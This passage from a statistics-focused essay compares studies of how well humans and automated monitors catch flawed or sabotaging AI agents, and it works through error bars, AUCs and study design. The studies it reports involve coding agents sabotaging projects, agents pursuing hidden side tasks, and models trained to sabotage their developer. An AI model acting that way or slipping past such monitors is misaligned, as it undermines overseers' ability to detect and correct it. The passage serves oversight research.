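The best option is to publish every score, with anonymous labels for the reader, case and task. Other researchers could then recalculate the variances for a different measure, mix of cases or design. The scores contain little information about the transcripts, so a company could often release the scores even if it has to keep the transcripts private.

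## What recent comparisons of monitors and reviewers can show

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 show how far results of this kind generalize. Three of them tested people. *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) tested whether software developers notice when their coding agent sabotages a project. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers catch mistakes in an agent's code when the code passes the available checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a redesigned display of an agent's steps helps people judge its answers.

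In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system checked the same sentences for factual errors. Two other studies tested only automated readers. METR measured how often monitors catch agents doing a hidden side task, and *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with separate language models at spotting harmful prompts.

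| Study | Readers | Cases and tasks | Who judged what | Main result | How uncertainty was computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coding With "Enemy"* | Over 100 developers | One coding task of about five hours | Each developer worked with one of four agents | 94% did not detect the sabotage; in a group with a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code | Headline percentages have no intervals |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | An agent's code for six short Python tasks | Everyone did all six tasks, two in each of three conditions | People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects | Regression with task as a predictor and errors clustered by person |
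| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 employees of a technology firm | Eight answers from a web-browsing agent, four of them wrong | Everyone judged all eight, four with each display | 73% of judgements right with the old display, 77% with the new one | Effect sizes with 95% intervals, paired by person for the overall comparison |
| Jain and colleagues | 475 crowd workers and one AI rater | 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers | The AI rated every sentence; the analysis used up to 28 ratings per person | AI right on 87.7%, people on 75.1% | Mixed-effects logistic regression |
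| METR | Language-model monitors | Agent runs combining six main tasks and nine side tasks | Monitors scored the same runs, with some exceptions | With GPT-5 as the agent, monitors caught 52% of side tasks without its reasoning and 80% with it | Bootstrap over runs |
| Oldfield and colleagues | Five probes and five external models | About 1,700 prompts | Every reader judged every prompt | F1 score of 88.5 for the best probe and 86.6 for the best external model | Probe scores averaged over five training seeds |

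### Many people, few tasks

The developer study comes closest to real working conditions, because people spent about five hours building something with the agent. Its design supports claims about similar developers doing this task. If 100 people took part and six detected the sabotage, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 2% to 13%, which is low even at the upper end.

The study provides much weaker evidence about differences between the four agents. Each developer worked with only one of them, so an agent could look easier to catch because it happened to get more careful developers. Random assignment removes systematic bias, but chance differences between the groups shrink only with more developers in each group.

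Suppose 25 developers worked with each agent, and four detected the sabotage with one agent while none did with another. Even a difference this large, 16% versus zero, gives p = 0.11 on a standard test. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing true detection rates of 6% and 16%, researchers would need about 150 developers per agent. They could instead have each developer work with all four agents, but this would take 20 hours per person, and anyone who found sabotage once would look for it the next time.

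If 25 people saw the monitor's warnings, the interval for the 56% who accepted the malicious code would run from 35% to 76%. This is well below the 94% who failed to notice sabotage, so the warnings probably helped on this task, although failing to notice sabotage is not quite the same as accepting the code. Both figures cover only malicious code, so they should be reported with a false alarm rate.

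A study with only one task can't show how much the detection rate depends on that task. Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in code, so they knew which code was wrong, and gave every participant correct code, code with a silent defect and code that visibly failed a check. People fixed the silent defect 75% of the time in a billing task and 8% of the time in a task called Conflicts, so a study using only the billing task would have made human oversight look much more effective than one using only Conflicts.

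About 12 people encountered the silent defect in each task, so some of that spread is due to chance. But if the six tasks were equally hard, groups of this size would typically produce a spread of about 36 percentage points, rather than the observed 67.

The overall rate was 39%. If the 71 attempts were independent, its 95% interval would run from 28% to 51%. For new tasks of the same kind, the interval depends on how much the six task rates differ. They span 67 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 26 points and a standard error for the average of 26/√6, or about 11 points. With only six tasks, the 95% interval is then roughly 12% to 67%.

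Dissanayake and colleagues say their overall findings "remain specific to the defects sampled". Their regressions are consistent with this limit because they adjust for the six tasks and cluster standard errors by person. The results therefore apply to similar programmers working on the same tasks.

The study gave each person only two silent defects, too few to measure individual differences in skill. From the published totals, six people fixed both, 16 fixed one and 14 fixed none, which is almost the split we would expect if everyone had the same 40% chance of fixing each defect. People probably do differ, though, because self-rated beginners fixed 17% of theirs and advanced programmers fixed 57% (p = 0.041 for the trend). Each person's two defects also came from different sets of tasks, and the fix rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. With so few attempts per person,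 it is hard to separate stable skill from these and other effects.

An audit at Anthropic had the opposite design, with one reader and a few cases. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, one person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models. In MRMC terms, the pair is a single reader. They identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company openly and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Catching three out of three is compatible with a true positive rate as low as 29%, and raising no false alarms on two benign models is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 84%. Five cases are enough to show that auditing *can* catch such a model, which is the only claim in the title.

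### What METR's error bars include

METR's bootstrap sets the threshold again in every resample, so the error bars include the uncertainty about where it should be. This matters because a threshold that flags 5% of METR's 120 benign runs depends on about six of them.

Some of METR's 95% intervals were about 50 percentage points wide when thresholds were reset each time, compared with at most about 10 points when thresholds were held fixed. Gao had the same difficulty setting alarm thresholds from a few dozen benign cases.

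METR's error bars still reflect only the variation expected across new runs of the same tasks, scored by the same monitors. METR says it has "a very small set of tasks" and plans to add more, which is the right remedy. *Interactive Monitoring* (2026) uses a bootstrap better suited to claims about new tasks. It resamples tasks, then agents within each task, and compares monitors only on the tasks and agents they share. METR could use the same method on its nine side tasks, but with so few tasks the intervals would be rough and probably too narrow.

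METR's design isn't fully crossed either. At OpenAI's request, only OpenAI's models monitored the GPT-5 runs with visible reasoning, and agents with visible reasoning did only some of the main tasks. The average catch rate for GPT-5 rose from 52% to 80% when monitors could see its reasoning, but some of that improvement could come from differences in monitors or tasks unless both averages use the same ones. METR warns against comparing GPT-5 directly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which access to reasoning raised the catch rate only from 72% to 78%. The two models' averages cover different kinds of runs, and the monitors saw only summaries of Claude's reasoning.

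In July 2026, METR corrected an error in these figures, which it had previously reported as catch rates of 30% without GPT-5's reasoning and 88% with it. The correction cut the apparent benefit from 58 points to 28, a bigger change than many of METR's error bars allowed for. Confidence intervals don't account for mistakes in the analysis. METR published the old and new numbers side by side, so others can see how much the conclusion changed.

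### People and an AI rating the same sentences

The study by Jain and colleagues is the largest of the six with human readers, and the only one to test people and an automated reader on the same cases. The 475 crowd workers provided an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The reference labels came from three raters in a separate pool who had special training in fact-checking.

The size of the AI's lead depends on whether it is compared with individual ratings or with a majority vote. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and the average individual rating on 75.1%, a gap of 12.6 points. When Jain and colleagues took the majority vote on each sentence, human accuracy rose to 80.6% and the gap fell to 7.1 points. The first comparison is relevant to a company that would have one person check each sentence, and the second to one that would pay five people to do so.

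The test of the second gap was a logistic regression with random effects for sentences and for the source of the label (AI or human). It doesn't measure how much individual people differ, because their labels had already been combined by majority vote. With 475 people, this is a small omission. If their accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of people would add only about half a point to the standard error of the average. The design therefore supports a claim about this AI rater, similar crowd workers and similar sentences. The sentences came from Google's Gemini chatbot in late 2023 and early 2024, and current chatbots may make different errors.

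The average accuracy of unassisted ratings also rose during the project, from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third, after the same pool of people had practised. Any conclusion about "readers like these" therefore has to include how experienced they are.

Jain and colleagues then combined AI and human ratings. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using human ratings for those sentences and AI ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more sentences out of 1,918 (p = 0.012). They chose the confidence cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain looks somewhat larger than it would be on new ones. But accuracy improved across a range of cut-offs, so the improvement doesn't depend on the exact one they chose.

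The evidence that AI assistance helps people is weaker. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, rated the less certain sentences either alone or with one of nine kinds of assistance. Only showing search results and quotations without the AI's verdict significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences (p = 0.023). This result would not be significant under a strict correction for nine comparisons, which requires p below about 0.006. The regression also included random effects for participants but not for sentences, so it supports a claim about similar people only on these 280 sentences.

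Combined accuracy rose to 91.3% when a later group received the same search results and quotations, but Jain and colleagues compared this with unassisted ratings from the first wave, before people had practised. In the third wave, combined accuracy reached 90.3% without assistance, and the search results and quotations no longer helped significantly (p = 0.647). Practice could therefore explain part of the earlier gain.

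Smaller comparisons often measure agreement instead of accuracy. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of agents on healthcare administration, compared a language-model judge's verdicts on 60 subtasks with those of four human reviewers. Each subtask had two reviewers, who did not see the judge's verdict, and 112 of the 120 reviews (93.3%) agreed with the judge. The reported interval for this agreement rate, 87.4% to 97.1%, treats the reviews as independent.

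We can check how much this matters from the published counts. The two people reviewing a subtask disagreed with each other four times, which accounts for four of the eight disagreements with the judge. The other four must come from two subtasks where both people disagreed with the judge. Counting each subtask once raises the standard error from 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points. The increase is small because each subtask had only two reviews. The correction doesn't account for the choice of the four reviewers, and all the subtasks came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.6.

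Other designs rule out a comparison with people. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled 200 examples of coding agents' behaviour, and their majority vote became the reference label. These labels can help in choosing among language-model judges, but they can't show whether a judge is better than an annotator, because each annotator helped decide the right answer.

### Probes against external models

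Oldfield and colleagues gave all their readers the same test prompts, so differences in difficulty can't explain the ranking. Their measure was the F1 score, which they report as a percentage:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

The scores were:

| Reader | F1 |
|---|---|
| Polynomial probe, which also uses interactions between activations | 88.5 |
| Linear probe | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.6 |
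| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.2 |
| o3-mini | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content | 76.9 |

An F1 score near 87 on a sample of 1,700 prompts has a standard error of about 0.9 if about half the prompts were harmful. The linear probe and GPT-4o mini are therefore statistically indistinguishable. The polynomial probe's lead of 1.9 points over GPT-4o mini is about 1.5 standard errors if the two readers' errors are independent, and about two if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Its lead over Claude 3 Haiku is much too large to be due to chance in sampling the prompts.

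Averaging over five seeds doesn't cover this uncertainty, because all five copies of a probe are tested on the same prompts. The choice of layer also affects the score. All the probes in this table use layer 40 of Google's Gemma 3 model. At layer 32, which did better on validation data, the linear probe scored 88.0.

The probes also had a large advantage because they had trained on tens of thousands of labelled prompts from the same collection, while the external models worked from instructions. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they did little to optimise those instructions. Their result is useful to a team that has plenty of labelled data and wants a monitor that takes little compute for similar prompts. To find out whether activations contain information that the text doesn't, researchers would have to train a text classifier on the same prompts.

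The external models were also small or old even in 2025. Apollo Research found that newer and larger models were usually better monitors, so the ranking is weak evidence about the models a company would use now. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reached a more cautious conclusion, finding that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models on datasets unlike the probes' training data.

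Oldfield and colleagues also tested their probes on other datasets, and the results show a weakness of F1. On ToxicChat, the polynomial probe's F1 fell to 57.7, although it still flagged 82% of the toxic prompts and only 8% of the others. If half the prompts had been toxic, those rates would have given an F1 of about 86. Only about 7% of ToxicChat prompts are toxic, so false alarms outnumber hits even at a fairly low false positive rate. Oldfield and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to a different definition of harm, which is plausible, but most of the fall in F1 comes from the rarity of toxic prompts. True and false positive rates would have made this clear.

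### How an MRMC analysis would work

The study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is small, but its design is close to a reader study in radiology. All 12 participants judged all eight answers, and the researchers balanced which answers appeared with which display. They said whether each answer was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Combining the judgment and the rating gives a 14-level suspicion score, from "correct" with full confidence to "wrong" with full confidence.

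The published percentages and averages are enough to work out these counts:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that people rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught exactly as many errors with each display. The rise in accuracy from 73% to 77% consists of two fewer false alarms.

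The new display looks worse when judged by confidence ratings. With the old display, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a correct one, so a low rating was a useful warning. That difference disappeared with the new display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report this false confidence prominently, but their test treats the 22 acceptances of wrong answers as independent, even though they came from 12 people and four answers.

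This could reverse the comparison between the displays. For the yes-or-no verdicts, the AUC rises from 0.73 to 0.77. If the confidence ratings within each group are roughly bell-shaped, the AUC for the 14-level scores falls from about 0.85 to 0.76. These are rough figures that pool everyone's ratings, and a proper analysis would take four steps:

1. Convert each of the 96 answers to a suspicion score.
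2. Calculate an AUC for each person with each display.
3. Leave out each of the eight cases in turn to estimate the covariances. A person saw different cases with the two displays, so Cov1 is zero. Cov3 is not, because the cases that some people saw with the old display are the ones others saw with the new.
4. Compare the average gap with its standard error, using a version of the Obuchowski-Rockette method that allows for this pattern.

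To do this, an analyst would need all 96 ratings, labelled by person, case and display, and the reference label for each case.

A fall of 0.09 could easily be due to chance. Each AUC would come from two wrong answers and two correct ones, which gives it a standard error of about 0.25. The gap averaged over 12 people would have a standard error of about 0.10, not counting the error they share from reading the same cases. If each person judged 40 answers instead of eight, this part of the standard error would drop to about 0.04. At five minutes per answer, that would take each person a little over three hours.
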